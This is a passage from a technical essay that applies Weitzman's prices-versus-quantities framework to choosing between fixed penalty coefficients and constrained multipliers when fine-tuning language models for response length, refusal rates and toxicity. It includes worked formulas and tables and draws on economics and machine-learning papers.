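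In Weitzman's extreme case, an organization can buy or sell a good outside at a fixed price, so the benefit curve is a straight line. A company that can rent more servers at a constant rate is close to this case. In the running example, the 400-token limit came from a serving budget. If the company could easily extend that budget, the formula would support a fixed penalty instead.

**A threshold.** The benefit of restraint can also change abruptly. Weitzman mentions the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. For an assistant, the threshold could be a latency deadline or the end of the context window, the maximum number of tokens that the model can handle at once. Going slightly over may make a reply useless, and staying far below brings little extra benefit. With $B'' = -0.8$,

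$$\Delta = \frac{0.09 \times (-0.8 + 0.2)}{2 \times 0.04} \approx -0.68.$$

The limit is now better by 0.68 points per reply. Only the value of saving tokens has changed.

A deadline can produce this slope even though it applies to each reply and the formula uses mean length. Suppose the assistant must discard any reply over 500 tokens, losing 3.3 points each time, and reply lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. At a mean of 400 tokens, it discards about 16% of replies. If $m$ is the mean length in hundreds of tokens, the expected loss per reply is $3.3\,\Phi(m - 5)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The marginal benefit of shortening replies is then 3.3 times the height of the normal curve at $m - 5$. At $m = 4$ this is $3.3 \times 0.242 \approx 0.8$, and it falls at a rate of 0.8 per further hundred tokens saved.

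This example also shows how rough the quadratic approximation can be. If marginal cost is equally likely to be 0.3 points above or below the estimate, the fixed penalty is actually worse than the limit by 0.40 points, while the approximation gives 0.68. Lowering the penalty to 0.5 points per hundred tokens, which is about the best single price here, reduces the difference to 0.15 points. But when marginal cost is high, the model then averages 700 tokens and misses the deadline on nearly every reply.

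The refusal test in the specification also has a threshold. A model that refuses 94% of the harmful questions fails, one that refuses 95% passes, and refusing 97% earns no extra credit. The choice is less clear for toxicity. If every toxic reply does the same amount of harm, the marginal benefit of preventing one is constant, and the formula supports a price however serious the harm is, though more serious harm calls for a higher price. A limit gains an advantage only if the harm per reply grows as toxic replies become more common.

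### When costs and benefits are related

Both cases assume that surprises about cost are unrelated to surprises about benefit. If they have covariance $\sigma_{\alpha\beta}$, the term $\beta x$ no longer averages zero, and Weitzman's formula becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(B'' + C'')}{2C''^2} - \frac{\sigma_{\alpha\beta}}{C''}.$$

A positive covariance favors a limit. With a fixed penalty, the model holds back less when restraint does more harm to the main objective, which would also be when restraint is most valuable. For example, users might ask more complicated questions than the trainer expected. Shortening the answers would then reduce helpfulness more, but saving tokens would also be worth more because the servers would be busier. A negative covariance favors a penalty. For example, if most users turn out to ask simple questions on their phones, short answers lose little and the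 users like them better.

In the case with nearly constant benefits, a covariance above 0.034 is enough to make the limit better. That is a correlation of about 0.38 if the uncertainty about marginal benefit is also 0.3 points. In *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, Stavins (1996) writes that environmental economists had generally treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant for two decades, and shows that the usual comparison of slopes can mislead when the uncertainties are correlated. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* for a pollutant that accumulates across borders. In their model, lasting cost shocks move the cost and damage curves together, which affects the ranking of prices and quantities as much as the ratio of the slopes does.

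A trainer will rarely know the covariance. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows the range of possible costs and the average marginal benefit but not how they are related. Marginal benefit does not change with quantity in this model, so a price would always be better under Weitzman's original formula. But Kang's regulator judges each policy by its worst case. Although the regulator can use any schedule of payments, the best policy by this standard is a simple minimum quantity.

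In the worst case, all the benefit comes from the situations where the producer does least. Anything extra the producer does in other situations is then worthless, so the regulator might as well require the same amount everywhere. If the regulator knows that restraint tends to be more valuable when it costs the producer less, a uniform price becomes the best policy again.

Kang limits the result to regulators who have little information and want the best worst-case outcome. That seems to describe a trainer dealing with rare but serious harms reasonably well, but focusing on the worst case is too cautious for ordinary token costs, because the trainer can usually find out what the savings are worth.

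### Flat and steep marginal costs

The slope of marginal cost, $C''$, also determines how strongly the model responds to a penalty. In the table, $\sigma$ stays at 0.3 and only $C''$ changes.

| $C''$ | Typical deviation in length with a fixed penalty | $\Delta$ if $B'' = -0.05$ | $\Delta$ if $B'' = -0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,500 tokens | −3.4 | −88 |
| 0.2 | 150 tokens | +0.17 | −0.68 |
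| 2 | 15 tokens | +0.02 | +0.01 |

When marginal cost is steep, a penalty and a hard constraint give almost the same result. This would happen if replies were already close to the shortest length that answers the question, because cutting them further would make them much worse and a weaker penalty would lengthen them only slightly. The choice can then depend on practical considerations, such as which method is easier to run.

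When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the penalty changes the length a lot. The first row is not a realistic forecast, because a 400-token reply cannot become 1,500 tokens shorter. In practice, the length would change until it reached a point where marginal cost was steeper. Weitzman makes a similar point about producers with only a few ways of making something. Their cost curves consist of straight segments joined at corners, and on a straight segment a price gives the planner practically no control over the amount produced.

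There is some evidence that marginal cost is nearly flat for reasoning models with long responses. Liu and colleagues started from a model that solved 51.06% of mathematics problems with an average of 5,176 tokens. After training with a limit of 2,000 tokens, it solved 50.28% with an average of 2,462, a loss of about 0.03 percentage points per hundred tokens saved. A second model fell from 46.71% to 44.63% as its average dropped from 9,940 tokens to 2,914, which is also about 0.03 points per hundred. These figures may overstate the accuracy lost by shortening responses. The second model lost slightly more accuracy with plain GRPO, which left its responses at 4,892 tokens, so some or all of the loss could have come from the additional training.

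These are averages over long stretches, and marginal cost could still rise steeply near the end of each stretch. But they suggest that a penalty slightly too high for this range would shorten responses drastically. Liu and colleagues saw something like this when they applied a multiplier to every token. Responses became extremely short and training could become unstable, so they changed the reward to penalize only tokens above the limit.

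GRPO may have contributed. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty. GRPO then divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the penalty's coefficient, so a tiny penalty favors shorter responses as strongly as a large one. The penalty's effective strength can therefore differ from the coefficient the trainer set.

Reasoning tokens are an awkward case for the formula because both slopes may be close to zero. If marginal benefit is exactly constant, a fixed penalty is better, and its advantage, $\sigma^2/2C''$, grows as marginal cost gets flatter. If marginal benefit is even slightly steeper than marginal cost, a limit is better, possibly by a lot. Most trainers could not measure the slopes precisely enough to tell which case applies.

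Weitzman concluded that "prices can be a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". The disadvantage of a price grows without bound as the marginal benefit curve gets steeper or the marginal cost curve gets flatter. Its advantage becomes very large only if both slopes are close to zero and marginal cost is the steeper of the two. He expected many planners who are unsure of the slopes to prefer quantities as the more conservative choice.

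He also extended the formula to a case in which the slope of marginal cost is itself uncertain. Let $\delta^2$ be the variance of the producer's response to a price change, relative to an average response of 1. If this is unrelated to $\alpha$, then

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''} + \frac{\sigma^2 B''\,(1 + \delta^2)}{2C''^2}.$$

Only the loss from variation grows. With $\delta = 1$, the advantage of a fixed penalty when benefits are nearly constant shrinks from 0.17 to 0.11, and its disadvantage in the threshold case grows from 0.68 to 1.58. This matters for fine-tuning because, as Ramirez and colleagues observe, the effect of changing a coefficient is often nonlinear and hard to predict, even within one task.

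### Measuring the slopes

A trainer can estimate $C''$ from two training runs with different fixed coefficients. If a run has converged, its coefficient equals the marginal cost at the length the model has reached, since otherwise the optimizer could still improve the penalized score by changing the length. Suppose a coefficient of 0.006 per token leads to 500 tokens and one of 0.010 leads to 300. Marginal cost has risen by 0.4 points per hundred tokens while the length has fallen by two hundred tokens, so $C'' = 0.4/2 = 0.2$. If the same change in the coefficient moves the length from 900 tokens to 100, marginal cost is much flatter and a fixed penalty is risky. A trainer who uses multipliers can instead set two limits and compare the values the multipliers settle at.

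Another method compares the results of the runs directly. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) used it in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* for controllers that heat and cool buildings. Lowering the penalty on discomfort increased discomfort by 0.00147 units and reduced energy and carbon costs by 0.00022. Dividing the cost reduction by the added discomfort gives an estimated shadow price of comfort of about 0.15. A trainer could similarly divide the change in helpfulness by the change in tokens. Two runs give only the average marginal cost between two lengths, so estimating the slope of marginal cost requires at least three runs.

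To estimate $B''$, the trainer has to look at how people will use the model and compare the value of saving another hundred tokens when replies average 500, 400 or 300 tokens. The saving on server bills may be nearly the same at each length, which would put $B''$ close to zero. If replies have a deadline, the trainer can count how many miss it at each average length and estimate the loss from each late reply.

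The remaining quantity is the uncertainty. If $s$ is the standard deviation of restraint across runs with the same coefficient, then $s = \sigma/C''$ and the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,(B'' + C'').$$

With $s = 1.5$, this gives the same +0.17 and −0.68 as before. The test runs should vary whatever the trainer will not know when choosing the coefficient. If the model and data will stay the same, changing the random seed is enough. If the trainer plans to reuse the coefficient on a new base model or a different mix of prompts, the test runs should vary those too.

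In the building experiment, Chen and colleagues compared a hard comfort constraint with a penalty. On the 30 scenarios used for tuning, the best penalty scored 0.2% better than the constraint. On 48 new buildings, the same penalty scored 3.9% worse, because the shadow price of comfort varied with the building and the climate. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix, while in Atlanta and Denver the scores did not change.

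Chen and colleagues also give a different rule for choosing between the methods. A constraint does as well as the best penalty if the requirement is worth more than its shadow price, and a penalty is better if the requirement is worth less. This rule compares the levels of marginal benefit and marginal cost, whereas Weitzman's compares their slopes. The rules differ because Chen and colleagues took the comfort requirement as given, while Weitzman's planner first chooses the quantity at which the expected levels are equal. A trainer whose limit is set by a contract or regulation faces something closer to the building problem, and one who is free to choose the limit faces something closer to Weitzman's.

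## Many prompts, repeated runs and mixed instruments

Weitzman's basic formula describes one producer who receives one price or one order that can't be changed later. A training run, however, covers thousands of prompts, the trainer can often repeat it, and a multiplier with an upper bound is partly a limit and partly a price. Economists have extended the formula to each of these conditions, but for factories and pollution, so the applications to training below are interpretations, like the mapping they build on.

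### Many producers

Weitzman also considers $n$ producers of the same good. The planner either names one price for all of them or gives each a separate quota. Each producer's marginal cost has variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the cost surprises of any two producers. If $C''$ is the slope of marginal cost for the whole group, the advantage of a price over quotas is

$$\Delta_n = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''} + \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

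As before, the first term is the saving from adjusting output to costs, and the second is the loss from letting total output vary. With one producer, or with perfectly correlated costs, the bracket equals 1 and the formula matches the earlier one. If the cost surprises are independent, one producer's cut tends to offset another's increase, so total output varies less. The saving is unaffected because each producer still adjusts to its own costs.

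This can reverse the earlier result for a threshold, where $\sigma = 0.3$, $C'' = 0.2$ and $B'' = -0.8$. With one producer, the quantity was better by 0.68 points. With four independent producers, the price and the quotas do equally well, and with a very large number the price is better by about 0.23 points. In a large group, the price is better whenever $\rho$ is below $C''/(-B'')$, which is 0.25 here.

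Each training prompt can count as a producer. Some surprises affect a single prompt, such as a geometry question that needs a longer explanation than the trainer expected. Others affect every prompt at once, such as a reward model that scores detail more highly than the pilot runs suggested. Over thousands of prompts the individual surprises average out, so the risk in a fixed penalty comes almost entirely from the shared ones.

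Weitzman warns that dividing the work efficiently does not help much if the total is wrong. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient because their costs differ, but offering a price per flight could produce too few flights, which would be a disaster.

### A cap per response, an average budget or a uniform price

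Separate quotas are a poor model of a limit on mean length because such a limit does not fix the length of each reply. Weitzman notes that it would be better in theory to fix the total and let a price divide it among producers. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams, 2002) develops this option. With tradable pollution permits, firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell permits to firms that cannot, until the last unit of reduction costs the same at every firm.

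A limit on mean response length works much like a permit market for tokens. The objective subtracts the multiplier $\lambda$ for every token, so the optimizer lengthens each response until another token would add less than $\lambda$ to the reward. The multiplier therefore acts as the permit price. A fixed penalty resembles a tax, and a cap on each response resembles a quota, although a response may stay below its cap.

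For example, suppose that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and that a reply of $L$ tokens earns a reward of $k \ln L$, with $k = 1$ for easy prompts and $k = 3$ for hard ones. If each reply is capped at 400 tokens, all replies grow to 400. The last token then adds 0.0025 to the reward on an easy prompt and 0.0075 on a hard one, so moving a token from an easy reply to a hard one would gain about 0.005. A limit of 400 on the mean length allows such moves, and the replies settle at 200 tokens for easy prompts and 600 for hard ones. Another token then adds about 0.005 on either kind of prompt, and the average reward is 0.26 points higher than under the cap, for the same number of tokens.

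If the trainer's estimates of $k$ are right, a fixed penalty of 0.005 per token gives these lengths too. The table shows what happens if the estimates are wrong, with the length for easy prompts first.

| True values of $k$ | Cap of 400 per reply | Mean limit of 400 | Penalty of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, as expected | 400, 400 | 200, 600 | 200, 600 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 400, 400 | 300, 500 | 300, 500 |
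| 1.5 and 4.5 | 400, 400 | 200, 600 | 300, 900 |

The penalty and the mean limit give different results only when the surprises do not cancel. In the last row, where both values of $k$ are 50% higher than expected, the penalty lets the mean rise to 600 tokens. If each token really lowers the score by 0.005 points, the penalty does better, because the 400 extra tokens in each pair of replies add 2.43 points and subtract 2.00. The limit does better if the servers cannot handle more than 400 tokens per reply on average.

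Williams proves that tradable quantities always beat fixed quotas when the goods are perfect substitutes and the cost surprises are independent. If the surprises are perfectly correlated, the two perform equally well, since nobody has a reason to trade. In Weitzman's notation, with correlation included, the advantage of tradable quantities over quotas is

$$(1-\rho)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}.$$

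Subtracting this from $\Delta_n$ gives the advantage of a price over a tradable total:

$$\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)\frac{\sigma^2\,(B''+C'')}{2C''^2}.$$

This is the one-producer formula, with the variance of the average surprise in place of $\sigma^2$. Whether a fixed penalty or a limit on the mean is better therefore still depends on the comparison of slopes, however many prompts there are, but the choice makes less difference. In the threshold case with many prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the penalty does better than separate quotas by 0.14 points, and the mean limit does better than the penalty by another 0.07.

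Tokens in different replies are perfect substitutes only if the trainer cares about their total, as with a serving bill. A limit on the mean suits that case. Williams also shows that tradable quantities are never the best choice when the value of one good does not depend on the quantity of the others. This applies to deadlines, because a reply that arrives too late is useless however short the other replies are. With a deadline, the trainer should therefore control each reply separately, with a cap or a penalty.

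Another complication is that all prompts share the same model parameters. Williams assumes that producing more of one good does not change the cost of producing another. If producing more of one good makes others cheaper to produce, tradable quantities do worse than they do in his model. Learning to answer easy questions briefly may make it easier for a language model to answer hard ones briefly too, but under a limit on mean length, the tokens saved on easy questions allow longer answers to hard ones.

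Whether the model meets the mean limit also depends on the mix of prompts. Once training ends, the multiplier no longer adjusts, and the model keeps writing 200 tokens for easy prompts and 600 for hard ones. If three quarters of users' questions are hard, the mean is 500. The model therefore behaves in use as if it had been trained with a fixed penalty per token.

### Revising the choice

Weitzman's comparison still matters when the multiplier is adaptive, because it would become irrelevant only with continual adjustment of the limit and an instant response from the model. An adaptive multiplier adjusts only the weight needed to meet the limit the trainer set. If shortening replies turns out to harm the main objective badly, the multiplier rises and the limit stays in place. The model also takes many updates to respond.

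A trainer who can repeat the run can adjust either a limit or a penalty. If the multiplier settles at 0.0075 when the trainer values a token at 0.005, the limit is too tight, and the trainer can loosen it for the next run. With a fixed penalty, the trainer can look at the resulting length and change the coefficient. Weitzman saw no basic difference in information between searching with prices and searching with quantities. With enough reruns, both searches should end at about the same model.

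How much a rerun is worth depends on the first choice. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, calculate how far a price set in advance falls short of the best possible outcome. If the benefits are known, the expected loss in the notation used here is

$$\frac{(B''/C'')^2\,\sigma^2}{2\,(C''-B'')}.$$

The loss from a quantity set in advance is $\sigma^2/2(C''-B'')$. For the two worked cases with a single producer, this gives the following losses in points per reply:

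| | Fixed penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant benefits | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Threshold | 0.72 | 0.05 |

These losses are also the most that a rerun could recover on average. A trainer who picked the better method has little to gain from a second run, so the choice matters most when one run is expensive. Pilot runs on a smaller model can reduce the uncertainty beforehand. If they halve $\sigma$, all four losses fall by three quarters, provided that the small model's costs resemble the large one's.

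Pizer and Prest's main result is more favorable to quantities. In their model, a government sets a policy for one period and updates it for the next after learning the true costs and benefits. Firms can save permits or borrow them from the future, and they know how the government will respond, so they bring today's permit price into line with the price they expect. The government can then choose the second allocation to make the outcome the best possible in both periods. A tax can stay at the wrong level until the government changes it, so in this model a tax is never better than permits.

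Pizer and Prest illustrate this with permits for sulfur dioxide in the United States. From 2004 the price of a permit responded to stricter rules planned for 2010, because firms could save permits for later. The price then fell when regulators reconsidered the rules and the courts rejected them. It reacted to bad news as quickly as to good news, whereas a tax would have kept some pressure on emissions in the meantime. When Pizer and Prest add political noise to the updates, taxes can again be the better policy. Which policy is better then depends on whether the noise is larger than the new information about costs and benefits.

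I doubt that this advantage carries over to reruns.

The optimizer has no information about the limit the trainer will set next time, and tokens saved in one run cannot be used in another. Pizer and Prest note that without trading between periods, Weitzman's original result holds again for the first period, and a single expensive run is in the same position.

Lasting cost surprises weaken the case for a price without necessarily overturning it. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *Stocks & Shocks*, argue that the usual case for taxing carbon, which rests on nearly constant marginal benefits, works only if cost surprises are temporary. A permanent surprise also changes emissions in every later year, so the slopes of marginal costs and benefits have to be compared over the whole period, and either a price or a quantity limit could be better. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities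 Under Uncertainty*, had allowed for correlation between years and still found a large advantage for prices in climate policy.

A company that releases four models a year on one annual serving budget has a similar problem. If one release averages 550 tokens instead of 400, the annual mean rises only to about 438, and a fixed penalty looks safe. But if users have permanently shifted to harder questions, all four releases may average 550, and whether the penalty is safe depends on the slope of benefits over the whole range from 400 to 550 tokens.

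The distinction also applies within a run. Parsons and Taschini calculate the cheapest way to keep total emissions under a fixed cap over many periods. If surprises are temporary and ten periods remain, the quantity should absorb nine tenths of a surprise and the price one tenth. If surprises are permanent, the price should absorb all of it. By analogy, a multiplier should hardly react to one batch of unusually hard prompts but should rise if the model is consistently more long-winded than expected.

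### Costs that respond to the method

Firms can buy equipment that changes the slope of their marginal cost, which we have so far taken as given. In *Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure* (Storrøsten, 2014), the regulator first announces a price or a tradable total. Firms then invest in technology, and only afterwards learn their exact costs. A larger investment flattens marginal cost, so a firm can change its output more cheaply.

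When the regulator sets a price, firms choose technology that is too flexible. They profit from producing a lot when it is cheap and little when it is expensive, and they ignore the harm that fluctuations in total output do to everyone else. With tradable quantities, total output is fixed, so this harm does not arise and the firms' choice is also best for society. The regulator can partly correct the problem by setting a different price, but that moves expected output away from the level where marginal cost equals marginal benefit.

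As a result, the relative slopes are no longer enough to determine which instrument is better. More expensive technology favors a price, for example, and the slope of marginal benefit does not affect the ranking in Storrøsten's model. In an illustration based on the European Union's emission target for 2020, tradable permits produced 1.2% more expected welfare than a price. The exact results depend on quadratic costs and a particular formula for investment.

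Fine-tuning may similarly change the marginal cost curve. A model that has learned to leave out repetition and needless introductions can cut more tokens before its answers get worse, so the curve may be lower or flatter than at the start. If $C''$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the typical error in length under a fixed penalty doubles from 150 to 300 tokens. When benefits are nearly constant, the penalty's advantage grows from 0.17 to 0.23 points, but at a threshold its disadvantage grows from 0.68 to 3.15 points.

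In fine-tuning, too, the slope can depend on the training method. A trainer should therefore measure it on models that have finished training, preferably with the method under consideration, and not by shortening the original model's answers. Storrøsten's explanation for the dependence does not apply here, since optimizers have no equivalent of his firms' decision to invest in flexibility because they expect their costs to vary.

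### Limits with a maximum price

A trainer can use different methods for different secondary objectives. Weitzman imagines a fishery with a large lake, where the cost of catching another fish is nearly constant, and a small pond, where it rises steeply. The best policy is a quota for the lake and a price for the pond. If unexpected changes in the cost of each good are independent, the planner can choose the method for each good separately. A trainer could combine a fixed penalty on length with a limit on refusals, but these choices are not fully separate because refusals also shorten the average reply.

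A single property can also be controlled with both a price and a quantity. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining tradable permits with charges. The regulator issues a fixed number of permits, charges a set price for pollution beyond them, and pays a lower set price for permits that firms leave unused. These two prices put a ceiling and a floor on the permit price. If cutting pollution costs about as much as expected, total pollution stays at the level the permits allow. If it costs much more, firms pay the charge and pollute more, and if it costs much less, they cut further and are paid for their unused permits.

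Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2018) describes such hybrids as more efficient than a pure tax or pure permits. Without a price ceiling, scarce permits could become more expensive than the damage the pollution does. The ceiling should be above the estimated best tax, to allow for errors in the estimate.

Restricting the multiplier to a range turns a limit into this kind of scheme. Let $m$ be the mean cost and $d$ the limit, and suppose that $\lambda$ must stay between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$. The multiplier's term in the objective becomes

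$$\min_{\lambda_{\min}\le\lambda\le\lambda_{\max}} -\lambda(m-d) = -\lambda_{\max}\max(0,\,m-d) + \lambda_{\min}\max(0,\,d-m).$$

The objective penalizes the model by the multiplier's maximum value for each unit above the limit and rewards it by the minimum value for each unit below. An ordinary multiplier has a minimum of zero, so the model gets no reward for going below the limit. If the trainer adds only a maximum, the result is a rectified penalty on the mean.

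The next table again covers a single kind of prompt, with reward $k \ln L$ and an expected $k$ of 2. It gives the mean length under a fixed penalty of 0.005, a limit of 400 tokens, and the same limit with the multiplier kept between 0.0025 and 0.0075.

| True $k$ | Fixed penalty | Limit | Limit with floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 | 400 | 320 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 800 | 400 | 533 |

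At $k = 4$, an unrestricted multiplier would need to rise to 0.010 to keep replies at 400 tokens, but the ceiling stops it at 0.0075. That ceiling makes sense if the company can rent extra servers at a cost equivalent to 0.0075 points per token, because shortening replies further would then lose more helpfulness than it saves in rent.

Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, explain why a price that rises with pollution helps. A single firm facing a price schedule equal to marginal damage chooses the best amount of pollution, even though the regulator does not know its costs. With several firms, the same rising schedule makes large polluters pay more for their last unit than small ones, so the total reduction costs more than necessary. Roberts and Spence's scheme avoids this by letting firms trade. According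 to Kennedy and colleagues, a uniform schedule should be steeper when more of the uncertainty about costs is shared and flatter when known differences between firms are larger.

For the same reason, a trainer with a serving budget who wants the penalty per token to rise with length should base it on the mean length, not each response's length. In the example with easy and hard prompts, a penalty on the square of each response's length, set to give a mean of 400 tokens, produces replies of 293 and 507 tokens. That recovers about three quarters of what the mean limit gained over the cap. The rest is lost because the penalty per token is higher for the hard replies.

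Regulators rarely use these hybrids, partly because they are complicated. Kennedy and colleagues add that the best settings for the Roberts and Spence scheme have an exact formula only under very special conditions. Complexity matters less in training, where restricting a multiplier takes one line of code. LACONIC also caps its multiplier, as Dai and colleagues did.

If meeting the limit would take a higher multiplier than the ceiling allows, training settles on a model that exceeds the limit. That may be acceptable for a serving budget that the company can extend, but not for the contract that allows at most 2% of harmless requests to be refused. If the multiplier gets stuck at its ceiling in that case, the trainer has to raise the ceiling, change the training data or renegotiate the contract.

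## Setting a fixed penalty coefficient

A fixed penalty is the easiest of the methods to add to an existing training program. Most of the work goes into finding the coefficient, which usually takes five steps:

1. Put the reward and the side property on comparable scales.
2. Choose a coefficient, if possible from an estimate of how much of the main objective one unit of the side property is worth.
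3. Train until both quantities have stopped changing.
4. Measure both on new prompts.
5. Raise the coefficient if the side property is over its limit, lower it if there is a lot of room to spare, and train again from the same starting model.

### Where training stops

Suppose that a model solves mathematics problems with accuracy $A(L)$, in percentage points, when its responses average $L$ tokens. With a coefficient of $\lambda$ points per token, training maximizes $A(L) - \lambda L$. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

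$$A'(L) = \lambda.$$

Training therefore stops where the accuracy lost by cutting another token equals the coefficient.

For example, let $A(L) = 90 - 60e^{-L/1000}$, so that accuracy approaches 90% as responses get longer. The table shows accuracy and the score after a penalty of 0.8 points per hundred tokens.

| Mean length | Accuracy | Accuracy lost by cutting 100 tokens | Score after penalty |
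|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67.9 | 2.2 | 59.9 |
| 1,500 | 76.6 | 1.3 | 64.6 |
| 2,000 | 81.9 | 0.8 | 65.9 |
| 2,500 | 85.1 | 0.5 | 65.1 |
| 3,000 | 87.0 | 0.3 | 63.0 |

The score is highest at about 2,000 tokens, but the peak is fairly flat, and responses 500 tokens longer or shorter score only about a point lower. A modest error in the estimated slope can therefore change the final length a lot. If shortening responses reduces accuracy by half as much as the trainer thought, the 60 in the formula becomes 30 and training stops at 1,322 tokens. Accuracy is then 82% instead of the 86% it would have been at the intended 2,000. On a curve of this shape, misjudging the slope by a factor of two in either direction changes the length by $1000 \ln 2$, or about 690 tokens.

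Stopping at 1,322 tokens is a failure if the trainer chose the coefficient to reach 2,000 tokens, but not if a hundred tokens really are worth 0.8 points.

### Putting the terms on comparable scales

The coefficient also depends on the units of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a penalty of 0.8 percentage points of accuracy per hundred tokens is 0.00008 per token. Reusing the 0.005 per token from the running example, where the reward was a helpfulness score, would subtract 10 from the reward for a 2,000-token response. Since a correct answer earns only 1, the model would get the highest reward by stopping almost immediately.

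Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid the problem by comparing each response with other responses to the same prompt. Their reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \mu}{s}\right)\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is the fixed coefficient. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct response of average length earns 0.90. One that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. Wrong answers earn nothing, and because $\alpha$ is below 1, even a very long correct answer beats a wrong one.

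This makes $\alpha$ easy to choose but harder to interpret, because it no longer sets a fixed penalty per token. Near the average length, an extra token adds $\alpha/4s$ to the penalty, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to that problem. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that is 0.00005 if $s$ is 1,000 tokens and 0.0005 if $s$ is 100. If easy problems have less variation in length, their penalty per token is higher. It can also rise during training as responses become shorter and more alike, with $\alpha$ unchanged. Arora and Zanette wanted to avoid penalizing hard problems for needing long answers, and this helps. But a trainer with a serving budget would make better use of it with a uniform penalty per token.

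Arora and Zanette tested zero and four coefficients between 0.05 and 0.4 on two small DeepSeek reasoning models. Each run took only 100 reinforcement learning steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH500 fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point. With $\alpha = 0.2$, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by two points. The percentage reductions in length were largest on easy problems, as the trade-off calculation would suggest. Compared with training at $\alpha = 0$, a coefficient of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on the school problems of GSM8K and by 22% on AIME.

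Larger coefficients gave shorter responses and lower accuracy, so a trainer could vary the coefficient to produce models with different trade-offs between length and accuracy. At a coefficient of 0.4, responses shortened very quickly and accuracy dropped more than at the other settings, perhaps because the model had no time to adapt. Some of the shortening came from the training itself, since responses on MATH500 and AIME got shorter even without a penalty. Arora and Zanette also acknowledge that $\alpha$ does not target a precise length, which applications with deadlines might need.

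Their reward works only if the training algorithm preserves the coefficient. As noted earlier, GRPO can cancel it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that every response to a prompt is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The shortest response is then $\alpha/2$ above the mean, and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so its advantage is

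$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3},$$

whatever the value of $\alpha$. When Arora and Zanette left the division in, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it. They solved this by subtracting the mean reward of the other responses and not dividing at all.

The choice of which responses to penalize also matters. In *Not All Tokens Matter*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several published length rewards, using the same learning algorithm for each. Without a length reward, the model solved 81.4% of MATH500 in an average of 2,771 tokens. Arora and Zanette's reward raised accuracy to 82.6% and cut the average to 2,395 tokens. O1-Pruner, which penalizes all responses uniformly, cut the average to 991 tokens but lowered accuracy to 74.4%. Part of the difference may reflect the strength of each penalty, since a weaker version of O1-Pruner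 would presumably have shortened responses less and reduced accuracy less.

### Measuring more than the reward

Training a model to give shorter responses can weaken abilities that accuracy on the training task doesn't measure. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a co-author applied Arora and Zanette's penalty to newer small models, including Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition held up. They then asked the model to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word. The original model was right 94% of the time, and the model trained with $\alpha = 0.4$ was right 84%.

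In half of its wrong answers, the trained model had checked whole paragraphs at a time, whereas the original model went through the text word by word. Asking the trained model to work step by step brought back word-by-word checking. With about 100 attempts per model, a drop of ten points is a little over two standard errors, so the evidence is only moderately strong. Training also had a good side effect. When a hint in the question had changed its answer, the trained model was more likely to say so in its shorter reasoning.

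A trainer who penalizes length should therefore include some tasks in step 4 that take patience to do well, such as proofreading or copying a long table. The penalty applies to all careful work that uses tokens, and the model may learn to cut such work short even on tasks that were not in the training data.

### The cost of searching

Step 5 can require many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, in which at most 50% of the weights should remain active. They tried a very low and a very high coefficient, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the share of active weights was within one percentage point of 50%.

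| Run | Coefficient | Active weights | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. For a large language model, six extra runs could be very expensive.

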